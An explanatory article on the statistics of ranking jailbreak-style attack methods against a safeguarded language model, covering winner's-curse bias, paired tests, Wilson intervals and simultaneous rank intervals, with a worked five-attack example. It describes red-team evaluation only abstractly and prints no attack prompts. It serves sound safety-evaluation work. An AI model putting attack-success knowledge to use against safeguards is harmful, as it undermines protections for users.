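# Ranking attack methods with stated confidence: simultaneous rank intervals and the winner's curse

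## What is compared when attacks are ranked, and why the top score is too high

Companies that build AI models train them to refuse certain requests, and evaluators check whether the refusals hold. An attack method is a fixed procedure for trying to make a model produce output that its safeguards should prevent. In an attack comparison, which is a common check, evaluators run several of these methods against one model and rank them by how often they succeed. A developer may then start by fixing the weakness that the top attack exploits, or quote the top score as an estimate of how vulnerable the model is. Both uses rely on a score from a finite set of test requests. That score is too high on average because the evaluators picked it for being the highest of several, a bias that statisticians call the winner's curse.

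### How an attack comparison is run

The model under attack is called the target model, and its settings stay the same throughout. The evaluators normally test every attack on the same set of prompts, each a request that the model should refuse. A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, marks each response as a success or a failure for the attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts marked as successes. Some evaluations instead grade how fully each response complies, for example from 0 to 1, and average the grades. Judges make mistakes, and may make more of them on one attack's outputs than on another's, but the statistics below do not account for these errors.

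Suppose attack T has an ASR of 0.65 and attack C has an ASR of 0.40. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to separate two claims. The first claim, that T succeeded more often on these prompts, is an indisputable description of the results. The second claim, that T is the stronger attack, is an inference about prompts that nobody ran, much as a drug trial supports a claim about patients outside the trial. This inference compares two quantities that the evaluators never observe and that the ASRs only estimate.

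*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test, here the prompts, as a random draw from a very large population of possible questions. The true score, which is unobserved, is the average over that population. The observed score differs from it for two reasons. The draw may contain unusually easy or hard prompts, and the model samples its responses at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise, and points out that only prediction noise matters to an evaluator who cares only about the particular prompts in the set. A claim that one attack is stronger than another is nearly always meant to apply beyond those prompts, so both kinds of noise matter.

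### Standard errors, coverage and ranks

The standard error measures how far an observed score typically falls from the true one. For success-or-failure marks on n independent prompts, with observed ASR p, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.50 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.05, and quadrupling the number of prompts halves it. For graded scores, the sample variance of the grades replaces p(1 − p).

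The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed score to 1.96 above. An ASR of 0.50 on 100 prompts gets an interval from 0.402 to 0.598. If evaluators repeated the evaluation many times, with new prompts and responses, and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. This long-run proportion is called the coverage. It is not the probability that the true score lies between 0.402 and 0.598, because the true score is fixed and a finished interval either contains it or doesn't.

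Coverage in this sense holds for one attack that the evaluators named before seeing the data. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (Perry, Xu and colleagues, 2024) states formally that the classical guarantee applies to a fixed index i and no longer holds when i is selected using the data, as it is when i is the attack that came top.

An evaluator with ten attacks may also want all ten intervals to be right together. The probability of that is called simultaneous coverage. For ten separate 95% intervals it is below 95%, and if their errors are independent it is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) explain in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that whenever every interval in a set is right, the winner's interval is right too, whichever attack wins. A set with 95% simultaneous coverage therefore gives the winner's interval at least 95% coverage, even though the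 winner is chosen after seeing the results.

Claims about pairs of attacks raise the same problem. The familywise error rate is the probability of making at least one false claim across all comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs at the 5% level without correction. At least one pair tested as different in 19% of the simulated evaluations. Six independent tests would have given 26%, but the rate was lower because tests that share a model are correlated. For five equal attacks, which make ten pairs, the rate is about 29% if their errors are normal and independent.

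The true rank of an attack is one plus the number of attacks with a strictly higher true score, so tied attacks share a rank. If five attacks had true scores of 0.78, 0.68, 0.68, 0.50 and 0.35, their true ranks would be 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5. A statement about ranks is correct only if many pairwise differences all have the correct sign, so *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) requires simultaneous coverage of the differences. The same requirement underlies simultaneous rank intervals, which are ranges of ranks, one per attack, that hold for all attacks at once.

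### Shared prompts and repeated responses

When all attacks run on the same prompts, their scores move together. A batch of prompts on which the model happens to give way easily lifts every ASR. Most of this shared luck cancels in the difference between two attacks, and an evaluator who ignores the sharing throws the cancellation away. Miller's formula for the standard error of a difference makes the saving explicit:

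SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B)),

where r is the correlation between the two attacks' marks across prompts. With r = 0 this is the formula for two separate experiments. In an example where the scores have a correlation of 0.5, Miller finds that pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third, at no cost in extra prompts.

In practice the evaluator doesn't need r and can instead subtract the two attacks' results prompt by prompt. Each prompt gives +1 if only A succeeded, −1 if only B did, and 0 if both or neither did. The average of these values is the difference in ASR, and their spread gives its standard error. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, note that only the prompts on which two candidates disagree contribute. If the attacks disagree on a share q of the prompts and the true difference is d, the standard error is √((q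 − d²)/n). Two attacks that succeed on nearly the same prompts are easy to tell apart even when their ASRs are close, because a small q makes the standard error small.

Dependence can also make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose an evaluator collects ten responses to each of 200 prompts. The simple formula would treat the 2,000 marks as if they came from 2,000 independent prompts, but ten responses to one easy prompt mostly give the same information, that the prompt is easy. Miller works out a case in which the prompts' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance between prompts is 1/12 and the average variance between responses to one prompt is 1/6. The correct standard error with ten responses each is √((1/12 + 1/60)/200), or 0.022, twice the 0.011 that the simple formula gives. More repeats can't bring the correct standard error below 0.020, because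 they reduce prediction noise but not data noise.

The remedy is to treat each prompt as a cluster. For repeated responses, it is enough to average the marks within each prompt and compute the standard error from the 200 averages. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, does the equivalent by resampling whole clusters instead of single marks. Prompts that are near-copies of one another, such as translations or rewordings of one request, also belong in one cluster. On three public tests, Miller found clustered standard errors 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times the naive ones, and in simulations by Mandujano Reyes the ratio averaged between 1.4 and 2.1. When the standard error doubles, a lead that looked convincing can fall within the range expected from chance.

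### The five-attack example

Take five attacks, A to E, on 200 shared prompts.

| Attack | Successes out of 200 | ASR | Lead over the next attack | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| B | 140 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| C | 132 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 4.0 |
| D | 100 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.75 |
| E | 70 | 0.35 | – | – |

The last column uses a standard error of 0.04 for every difference, which is a plausible simplification. If the marks of different attacks were uncorrelated, the ten differences would have standard errors between 0.043 and 0.049, and a mild positive correlation would lower them to about 0.04. For A and B, 0.04 corresponds to the two attacks differing on 66 of the 200 prompts, with A alone succeeding on 43 and B alone on 23.

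A second simplification treats the errors of the five scores as independent wherever a calculation involves several attacks at once. Each score then carries an error of 0.04/√2, or 0.028. (Strictly, the two assumptions don't fit together with the binomial formula. They keep the arithmetic readable, and nothing below turns on the third decimal.)

### Why the top score is too high

Each observed score is a true score plus an error. For an attack chosen in advance, the error averages zero, so the score is too high about as often as it is too low. An evaluator who picks the highest score is selecting partly for strength and partly for error, so the top attack is more likely than the others to have a score that is too high.

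The effect is easiest to see when all the attacks are equally strong. Suppose ten attacks each have a true ASR of 0.50 and run on 100 prompts, with independent errors. Every score then has a standard error of 0.05, and the top attack wins only because its error was the largest of the ten. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The largest of ten such variables falls below x only if all ten do, which has probability Φ(x)¹⁰, and the mean of that distribution is 1.54. The expected top score is therefore 0.50 + 1.54 × 0.05, or about 0.577, which is nearly eight percentage points too high even though each attack's own score is unbiased.

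The 95% interval around the top score is also unreliable. It lies entirely above 0.50 whenever the top score exceeds 0.598, which happens if any one of the ten attacks scores that high. Each attack stays below 0.598 with probability 0.975, so all ten do with probability 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%. (The interval lies entirely below 0.50 only if all ten scores fall below 0.402, which practically never happens.) The 95% interval therefore contains 0.50 only about 78% of the time.

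| Equal attacks | Average of the largest error, in standard errors | Expected top score | Coverage of the usual 95% interval around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.528 | 95% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.558 | 88% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.577 | 78% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.593 | 60% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.612 | 28% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.625 | 8% |

As the number of attacks grows, the inflation rises slowly while the coverage falls sharply. Correct coverage does not prove that a score is unbiased. In the row for two attacks, the top score is already almost three points too high on average, but the coverage is still 95% because the extra misses on the high side exactly replace the misses that have vanished on the low side.

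A popular shortcut estimates the largest of K errors as √(2 ln K) standard errors. Hu and Tang warn that it holds only for large K, since for four candidates it gives 1.67 instead of the correct 1.03. For ten attacks it would give 2.15 instead of 1.54, and an evaluator who used it would expect a top score of 0.607.

The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win it. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) cites Capen, Clapp and Campbell's 1971 article on competitive bidding for this observation.

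The winner's curse also appears in real benchmark data. Xu and colleagues took 14 public benchmarks that rank language models, split the tasks of each at random into halves, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. They repeated this 200 times per benchmark. Averaged over the benchmarks, the mean error of the first-placed model's score was 2.38 percentage points in size; for places two to five it was between 1.1 and 1.4 points. Half a benchmark is noisier than a whole one, so the inflation on the full task set should be smaller by a factor of about 1.4. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks with 173 entries, they estimated that the leaders' score of 79.2% was inflated by 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. These entries are models, but the same arithmetic applies when picking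 the highest-scoring attack.

Hu and Tang measured how the overestimate depends on sample size in a different setting. They had language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept the best-scoring version if it beat the original. Among 72 versions kept after a first round, the measured gain exceeded the gain on 600 separate questions by an average of 9.1 points when the selection used 16 questions, 3.2 points with 64 and 0.1 with 256. Their model of the noise predicted 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. The predictions agreed with the measurements only on average, and were off by several points in single settings.

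When attacks are equally effective, the expected inflation of the top score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. For ten such attacks, reducing it to one percentage point would mean increasing the number of prompts from 100 to about 5,900.

Scores near the bottom also tend to be too low, because an attack is more likely to rank there when chance has lowered its score. The lowest score among the ten equal attacks averages 0.423. A ranking therefore makes the attacks look more different than they are.

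### Correlated errors and unequal attacks

Ten equally strong attacks with independent errors are close to a worst case. Real comparisons differ from this case in two ways, both of which reduce how much the top score is overestimated.

The first is the correlation that shared prompts produce. Each attack's error has a part common to all attacks and a part of its own. The common part raises or lowers every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which attack wins, and it averages zero. The inflation therefore comes only from the individual parts. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the individual part has standard error SE × √(1 − r), so the inflation is also multiplied by √(1 − r). For the ten attacks, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the expected top score from 0.577 to 0.554, and a correlation of 0.9 lowers it to 0.524. An evaluator who treats correlated errors as independent will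 overstate the winner's curse. The common part adds no bias, but it still makes the top score uncertain, so the interval has to allow for it.

The second is that attacks differ in strength. The winner's error can never exceed the largest error in the field, so the figures for equal attacks are a ceiling. How far below it the inflation falls depends on the gaps near the top, and two attacks are enough to see how. Let the stronger one lead by a true gap g, and let s be the standard error of the observed difference. The top score is the weaker attack's score plus the observed lead of the stronger one, if that lead is positive, and plus nothing if it isn't. With normal errors, its average exceeds the weaker attack's true score by

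g × Φ(g/s) + s × φ(g/s),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The stronger attack wins with probability Φ(g/s), so the winner's true score exceeds the weaker attack's by g × Φ(g/s) on average. Subtracting leaves the inflation:

s × φ(g/s).

The inflation is smaller when the attacks succeed on the same prompts, because this correlation makes s small. It also shrinks quickly as the gap grows, because φ falls. At a gap of two standard errors, the inflation is about 14% of its value at a tie, and at three it is about 1%.

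Xu and colleagues worked through two such cases with 500 tasks and independent outcomes. With true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5%, the winner's score was 1.25 points too high, and in simulation the worse model won 43% of the time. With rates of 50% and 60%, the winner's score was too high by less than a hundredth of a point. The formula gives the same values. So several attacks with success rates close to the best one add a good deal to the winner's curse, even in a short list, while a long list of much weaker attacks adds very little.

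### An inflated score and a wrongly named winner

The winner's score can be wrong even when the choice of winner is right. In the ten-attack case, the score is badly inflated, but any choice of winner is correct because all ten attacks tie for first. When the attacks are unequal, an evaluator can name the wrong winner as well as overstate its strength.

Writers on the winner's curse have not agreed on which true score to hold the observed one against. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a paper on choosing treatments after randomized experiments, sort the competing definitions into three quantities. In the terms of an attack comparison they are:

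- The selective winner's curse is the winner's observed score minus the winner's own true score.
- The global winner's curse is the winner's observed score minus the true score of the truly strongest attack.
- Regret is the true score of the strongest attack minus the true score of the attack that won.

The selective curse minus the global curse equals the regret, because both curses are measured from the same observed score, which cancels in the subtraction. Suppose A scored 0.80, its true score is 0.74, and B's true score is 0.76, the highest of the five. The selective curse is then 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06, the global curse is 0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04, and the regret is 0.76 − 0.74 = 0.02.

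Berman and colleagues derive the upward bias without assuming a normal distribution. The maximum is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the highest observed score is at least as large as the highest of the averages, which is the true score of the strongest attack. The global curse is therefore never negative on average. Regret is never negative, so the selective curse is on average at least as large as the global one.

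In the near-tie in *SOTA or Luck?*, the winning score averaged 51.51%, the winning model's true rate averaged 50.28%, and the better model's true rate was 50.5%. The selective curse was therefore 1.23 points, the global curse 1.01 points, and the regret 0.22 points.

For two attacks, average regret is g × Φ(−g/s), the gap between them times the probability of picking the worse one. With s = 0.04, as in the five-attack example, the quantities are as follows, in percentage points.

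| True gap | Selective curse | Chance of naming the weaker attack | Regret | Global curse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | – | 0 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 31% | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 16% | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 2.3% | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.6% | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Score inflation is greatest at an exact tie, where either choice of winner loses no strength. Regret peaks at a true gap of about three points, where mistakes are still common and each one loses some strength, but even there it stays below 0.7 points. Confusing two close attacks therefore loses little strength, although it may matter a great deal to a developer who repairs the wrong weakness.

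The quantity an evaluator should care about depends on how they will use the top score. An evaluator who will rerun attack A on new prompts and wants to predict the result needs the selective curse to be small. One who quotes A's score as the success rate of the strongest attack in the set needs the global curse to be small. For an evaluator choosing which attack to study first, the relevant quantity is regret, which does not depend on the reported score.

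In the five-attack example, the selective curse is at most 1.16 × 0.028, or 3.3 points, which it would reach if all five attacks were equally strong. They aren't, since E trails A by more than eleven standard errors. If A, B and C were tied and the other two were too weak to come top, the expected inflation of the top score would be 2.4 points. If A truly led B by the recorded ten points, the inflation would be less than a tenth of a point. The recorded lead doesn't show which case holds, because an attack that came top through luck has an inflated lead as well as an inflated ASR.

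## Reporting a separate interval for each attack

Most evaluators who report uncertainty give each attack its own 95% interval and run a paired test on the few pairs that interest them. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), a comparison of 19 models on shared test items, does this. Many safety evaluations do less. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report that the usual sets of harmful prompts have only 100 to 500 items, some papers use as few as 40, and authors rarely state any uncertainty. With 40 prompts, an ASR of 0.50 has an interval from about 0.35 to 0.65, and reporting even that interval would stop readers from trusting a five-point lead.

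### The Wilson interval

The usual interval is unreliable when the success rate is near 0 or 1. If an attack fails on all 200 prompts, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0, even though 200 failures don't prove that the attack never works. With one, two or three successes, the lower end falls below zero.

The Wilson interval avoids both faults because it takes the standard error from each candidate true rate θ and not from the observed rate p. It contains every θ that satisfies

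|p − θ| ≤ z × √(θ(1 − θ)/n), with z = 1.96.

Solving for θ gives the two ends:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The centre of this interval is the success rate after adding about two successes and two failures to the data, so it is slightly closer to 0.5 than p is. For 0 successes out of 200, the interval runs from 0 to 0.019. Smaller samples give wider intervals. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), which has 30 responses per condition, gives an interval of 0 to 0.114 for 0 successes and 0.886 to 1 for 30 successes.

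Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared the methods on simulated evaluations whose true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, while the Wilson interval stayed close to its stated level even on much smaller sets. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval, also common, was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one.

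The choice between the usual interval and the Wilson interval matters less for rates near the middle of the range and for larger sets. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses Wilson intervals because many of its rates are near zero, and notes that the two kinds become nearly identical as n grows. For attack A in the five-attack example, the usual interval is 0.745 to 0.855 and the Wilson interval is 0.739 to 0.850.

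| Attack | ASR | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.739 to 0.850 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.633 to 0.759 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.592 to 0.722 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.431 to 0.569 |
| E | 0.35 | 0.287 to 0.418 |

The Wilson formula, like the simple standard error, assumes independent prompts, so repeated responses to the same prompt still need to be clustered. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), repeated trials shared a prompt, and resampling whole clusters made the intervals a median of 4.1 times wider.

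### McNemar's test for two attacks

An interval for each attack doesn't use the fact that the attacks ran on the same prompts. McNemar's test does. Suppose that A and B both succeed on 120 of the 200 prompts, both fail on 20, A alone succeeds on 40, and B alone succeeds on 20. The totals match the example, with 160 successes for A and 140 for B. (This split is slightly rounder than the 43 and 23 behind the standard error of 0.04, and gives 0.038.)

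The test sets aside the 140 prompts on which the attacks agree. If the attacks are equally strong, each of the other 60 is as likely to favour A as B, so the number that favour B behaves like the number of heads in 60 tosses of a fair coin. The two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20, in either direction:

p = 2 × P(20 or fewer heads in 60 tosses) = 0.013.

The difference in ASR is 0.10, with a 95% interval from about 0.025 to 0.175.

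This exact version of the test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false-positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5%, the rate averaged 2.0%. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Its false-positive rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. For A and B, it gives a p-value of 0.010. Evaluators of language models still use the conservative versions. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a new Yiddish model with one existing model, uses the exact test, and the Ukrainian study uses a continuity-corrected approximation that Fagerland and colleagues found just as conservative.

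### Why this may be enough

Separate intervals are easy to check, since a reader can recompute each one from the success count and the number of prompts. They also don't change when someone adds a sixth attack to the table. Miller recommends a similar approach for comparing two models, with a standard error beside each score and an interval for the paired difference, and does not include a correction for multiple comparisons.

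Correction also makes no difference to whether large gaps are significant. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the ten pairs in the five-attack example must have a p-value below 0.005. With a standard error of 0.04 for each difference, eight of the ten pairs pass. C's lead over D is four standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.00006, low enough to pass even with 500 comparisons. Only A's lead over B and B's lead over C fail, so an evaluator who cares about neither can leave the correction out without losing anything.

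Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, make a similar argument for a real comparison of ten attack methods. Their benchmark has 200 prompts, and a judge scores each response by the share of required points it contains. To check whether 200 prompts were enough, they used the bootstrap, which draws prompts at random from the existing results and recalculates the scores each time. They did this 1,000 times for sample sizes from 10 to 200. At 200 prompts, the 95% interval for an ASR was 6.21 percentage points wide on average. Since gaps between methods "typically exceed 10%", they concluded that the benchmark could tell methods apart, with power above 90% in pairwise comparisons. (Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists.)

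The claim is sound for a ten-point gap. An interval 6.21 points wide implies a standard error of about 1.6 points for each score and, if the errors are independent, about 2.2 points for the difference between two scores. A ten-point gap is then about 4.5 standard errors, and a test at the 5% level would almost always detect it.

But many of the benchmark's gaps are smaller. In Huang and colleagues' published averages, only 22 of the 45 pairs of methods differ by more than ten points, and the widest gap between neighbours in the ranking is 6.5 points. Those averages are an imperfect guide, because four of the methods ran on only two of the five target models. The top method led the next by less than ten points on three of the five targets. For a five-point gap, the same arithmetic gives a power of about 60%.

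The stated power also applies to one pair at a time. Ranking ten methods requires ordering all nine neighbouring pairs correctly. Even if each test had 90% power and the tests were independent, all nine would succeed only 39% of the time. Power also doesn't limit false claims, which become more likely as the evaluator tests more pairs. Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 shared questions, where the best and worst were only 5.3 points apart. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple testing, and three did afterward.

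Any bootstrap curve of interval width flattens as prompts are added, because the width falls in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. The flattening towards 200 prompts therefore doesn't show that 200 is adequate, though Huang and colleagues take it as a sign that it is. The figure of 6.21 points also doesn't apply to other evaluations, because it comes from graded and mostly low scores. A to E have intervals 11 to 14 points wide with the same number of prompts.

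### Overlapping intervals

A reader who sees only separate intervals will tend to compare them by eye and call two attacks tied if their intervals overlap. Those of A and B overlap between 0.739 and 0.759, yet McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.013. The eye and the test disagree because they apply different thresholds. For the usual intervals, the overlap ends only when the gap exceeds

1.96 × (SE(A) + SE(B)),

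whereas a test on independent samples needs a gap of only

1.96 × √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²).

When two attacks have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals separate only if the difference between the attacks is at least 1.41 times what a 5% test requires. Requiring the intervals to separate therefore amounts to testing at about 0.6%. *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a paper on comparing ecological samples, confirms this with a simulation in which the 95% intervals of two populations with the same mean overlapped 99.46% of the time. Intervals at the 84% level overlapped about 95% of the time, so some authors draw those when they want readers to compare by eye. That works for independent samples with similar standard errors. When attacks are tested on the same prompts, the right level depends on how strongly each pair of attacks is correlated, so one set of intervals can't suit every pair.

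For a single pair of attacks, it is safe to infer a difference when the intervals do not overlap. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to household health surveys, points out that if two 95% intervals do not overlap, a test of the difference will give a p-value below 5%. This holds even when both attacks are tested on the same prompts, because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors. The gap between the intervals of C and D is therefore good evidence that C is stronger, provided that the evaluator planned to compare C with D before seeing the results.

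### Comparisons named in advance

That proviso matters because an evaluator who chooses the comparison after seeing the results makes more false claims. Suppose one established attack and four new ones are all equally strong, with independent errors. An evaluator who compares one named new attack with the established one has a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring the new one stronger. If the evaluator instead compares whichever new attack scored highest, the chance rises to about 8%. Using a Wilson interval for the best of the four doesn't help, because the winner's curse affects it in the same way as the usual interval.

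Defenders of separate intervals reply that a question fixed beforehand needs no correction. Suppose a developer has strengthened a model against attack B and wants to know whether attack A now works better. The evaluator writes this question down before running the test and reports the answer whatever it is. If A and B are equally strong, the chance of falsely claiming a difference is at most 5%, whether or not the same evaluation also tests C, D and E. Requiring a stricter threshold because other attacks appear in the table would only make a real difference between A and B harder to detect.

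This reply is correct for one named pair but weakens as more pairs are named. An evaluator who plans 28 comparisons and then highlights the few that came out significant is still selecting comparisons by their results. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) corrects for this by reporting p-values under Holm's correction, a less strict version of Bonferroni's, once for all 40 of its tests and once for the 28 it had planned. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) corrects jointly over 408 comparisons. Without correction, 408 tests at the 5% level could produce about 20 false positives even if no real differences existed.

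Naming an attack in advance can also justify a claim about first place. Suppose the evaluator predicted before the run that A would be the strongest of five attacks, and agreed to say so only if A beat each of the other four in a separate test at the 5% level. If the claim is false, at least one rival is at least as strong as A, and the test against that rival would wrongly favour A at most 2.5% of the time. The evaluator would therefore make a false claim no more often than that, even without correcting for having run four tests. In the five-attack example, A passes all four, since its smallest lead, over B, has a p-value of 0.013. An evaluator who chose A only because it scored highest can't use this argument, because any of the five could have scored highest and been given the same four tests.

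## Giving every attack a simultaneous rank interval

An evaluator who did not predict the winner can still make valid claims about ranks. One way is to give every attack a range of ranks, such as first to second, with the ranges wide enough that all of them are correct at once in at least 95% of evaluations. The evaluator can then choose any attack after seeing the results and quote its range without further correction. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) gives a general method for building these simultaneous rank intervals. The paper applies the method to league tables of countries and neighbourhoods, but it requires only estimated scores and a measure of their errors, so it also works for attacks.

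### From scores to ranges of ranks

The construction has five steps.

1. Put the marks in a table with one row per prompt and one column per attack. The column averages are the ASRs. The covariance matrix of the columns, divided by the number of prompts, estimates how large the errors of the scores are and how far they move together. If there are several responses per prompt, average them first, so that each prompt still has one row.
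2. For each pair of attacks j and k, compute the difference in ASR and its standard error, SE(j, k) = √(v(j) + v(k) − 2c(j, k)), where v is a variance from the matrix and c a covariance.
3. Simulate how large the largest lead becomes by chance. A computer draws one error Z for each attack from a normal distribution with the estimated covariance matrix, and records the largest value of |Z(j) − Z(k)|/SE(j, k) over all pairs. It repeats this thousands of times. The critical value is the number that the recorded maximum stays below in 95% of the draws.
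4. Give each difference an interval that extends the critical value times SE(j, k) on either side of the observed difference. If the interval for j minus k lies wholly below zero, k is significantly stronger than j. If it lies wholly above zero, k is significantly weaker.
5. For each attack, count the significantly stronger rivals, S, and the significantly weaker ones, W. With K attacks in total, the rank interval runs from S + 1 to K − W.

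The third step replaces the usual critical value of 1.96. A single standardized error stays within 1.96 in 95% of evaluations, but the largest of ten does so less often. The simulation uses only the errors, so it doesn't require assumptions about how strong the attacks are. For equally precise scores with independent errors, the critical value is 2.73 with five attacks, 3.16 with ten and 3.54 with twenty. These values stay the same if all pairs of errors have the same positive correlation, because the common part of the errors cancels in every difference. Shared prompts still help by reducing the standard errors of the differences.

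### Why coverage of the differences gives coverage of the ranks

Suppose every interval for a difference contains its true value. If the interval for j minus k lies wholly below zero, the true difference is negative, so k is stronger than j. There are S such rivals, so at least S attacks are stronger than j, and j's true rank is at least S + 1.

Likewise, the W rivals counted as weaker really are weaker. At most K − 1 − W of the K − 1 rivals can be stronger than j, so its true rank is at most K − W. The same reasoning applies to every attack at once, so all the rank intervals are correct whenever all the difference intervals are, which happens in at least 95% of evaluations.

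Tied attacks share the best rank available to them, but the same intervals are valid if a reader gives them the worst rank or one in between. The W weaker attacks always rank below the tied group, so even the group's worst rank is at most K − W.

The rank intervals can all be correct even when some of the intervals for differences are wrong. If a true difference is 0.20 and its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.18, the interval misses the true value but has the right sign, so the error doesn't make any rank interval wrong. Real coverage is therefore often above 95%. In *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*, Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018) prove that a closely related method has exactly 95% coverage when all the true scores are equal, and they describe it as conservative otherwise. In their simulations with ten institutions whose true scores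 all differed, the intervals were all correct in at least 99% of samples.

Mogstad and colleagues' guarantee is approximate for any finite number of prompts and improves as prompts are added. They prove that it is also uniform, meaning the approximation remains valid when several true scores are close together or tied. This matters because attacks with nearly equal scores have the most uncertain ranks. The guarantee assumes that the sample size is fixed beforehand and the results are analyzed only once.

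### The five-attack example

Every difference has a standard error of 0.04 and the critical value is 2.73, so a lead must exceed 2.73 × 0.04 = 0.109 to be statistically significant. Eight of the ten leads do, but A's lead of 0.10 over B and B's lead of 0.04 over C do not.

| Attack | ASR | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | none | C, D, E | 1 to 2 |
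| B | 0.70 | none | D, E | 1 to 3 |
| C | 0.66 | A | D, E | 2 to 3 |
| D | 0.50 | A, B, C | E | 4 |
| E | 0.35 | A, B, C, D | none | 5 |

The evaluator can publish the whole table with 95% confidence that all five ranges contain the attacks' true ranks. The ranges allow only three strict orders of the top three attacks: ABC, ACB and BAC.

An attack is in the top k if the upper limit of its rank interval is at most k. Here A is in the top two, and B and C are in the top three. In July 2025, researchers compared ten fine-tuning attack conditions on 60 prompts. They used rank intervals to place one condition first on two models, in the top two on a third and in the top three on a fourth.

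If A had succeeded 162 times instead of 160, with the same standard error, its lead over B would have been 0.11 and its rank interval would have contained only first place. The result for A is therefore fragile, while D and E would keep their places under any reasonable change to the method.

### When one attack was named in advance

If the evaluator had named A before the run and wanted only its rank, only the four of the ten differences that involve A would matter. In the third step, the computer would take the largest standardized error over those four. That would lower the critical value to 2.44 and the required lead to 0.098. A's lead over B would then be large enough to put A first.

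This range is a marginal rank interval, meaning that its 95% confidence applies only to the named attack. If all five attacks were equally strong and the evaluator built a marginal interval for each, all five intervals would be correct only about 90% of the time. The 95% guarantee also does not cover the marginal interval of whichever attack ranked first, because the evaluator chose that attack after seeing the scores.

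The uncorrected tests that suffice for a predicted winner require a lead of only 1.96 standard errors, because they can support just one claim, that A is first. If A had failed any of them, the evaluator would have had nothing to report. A marginal rank interval needs a larger critical value because it provides a range of ranks, such as second to fourth, whatever the results.

A simultaneous interval can be only slightly wider than a marginal one. Estonia had the highest score among OECD countries in the 2018 PISA reading test for 15-year-olds. Mogstad and colleagues give its rank a marginal interval of 1 to 5 and a simultaneous interval of 1 to 6.

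### Step-down testing

The critical value of 2.73 allows for all five attacks being equally strong, which looks too cautious once the first pass has shown that eight pairs differ. Step-down testing lets the evaluator recompute the critical value for the remaining hypotheses, test them again, and repeat until a pass produces no new rejections.

Ranking two attacks requires knowing which is stronger, so an evaluator who correctly finds that they differ can still rank them wrongly by naming the weaker one as stronger. Statisticians call this a directional error. Mogstad and colleagues require that the probability of any mistake, whether a false difference or a wrong direction, be at most 5%. The one-pass intervals meet this requirement automatically, because an interval that contains the true difference and excludes zero has the right sign.

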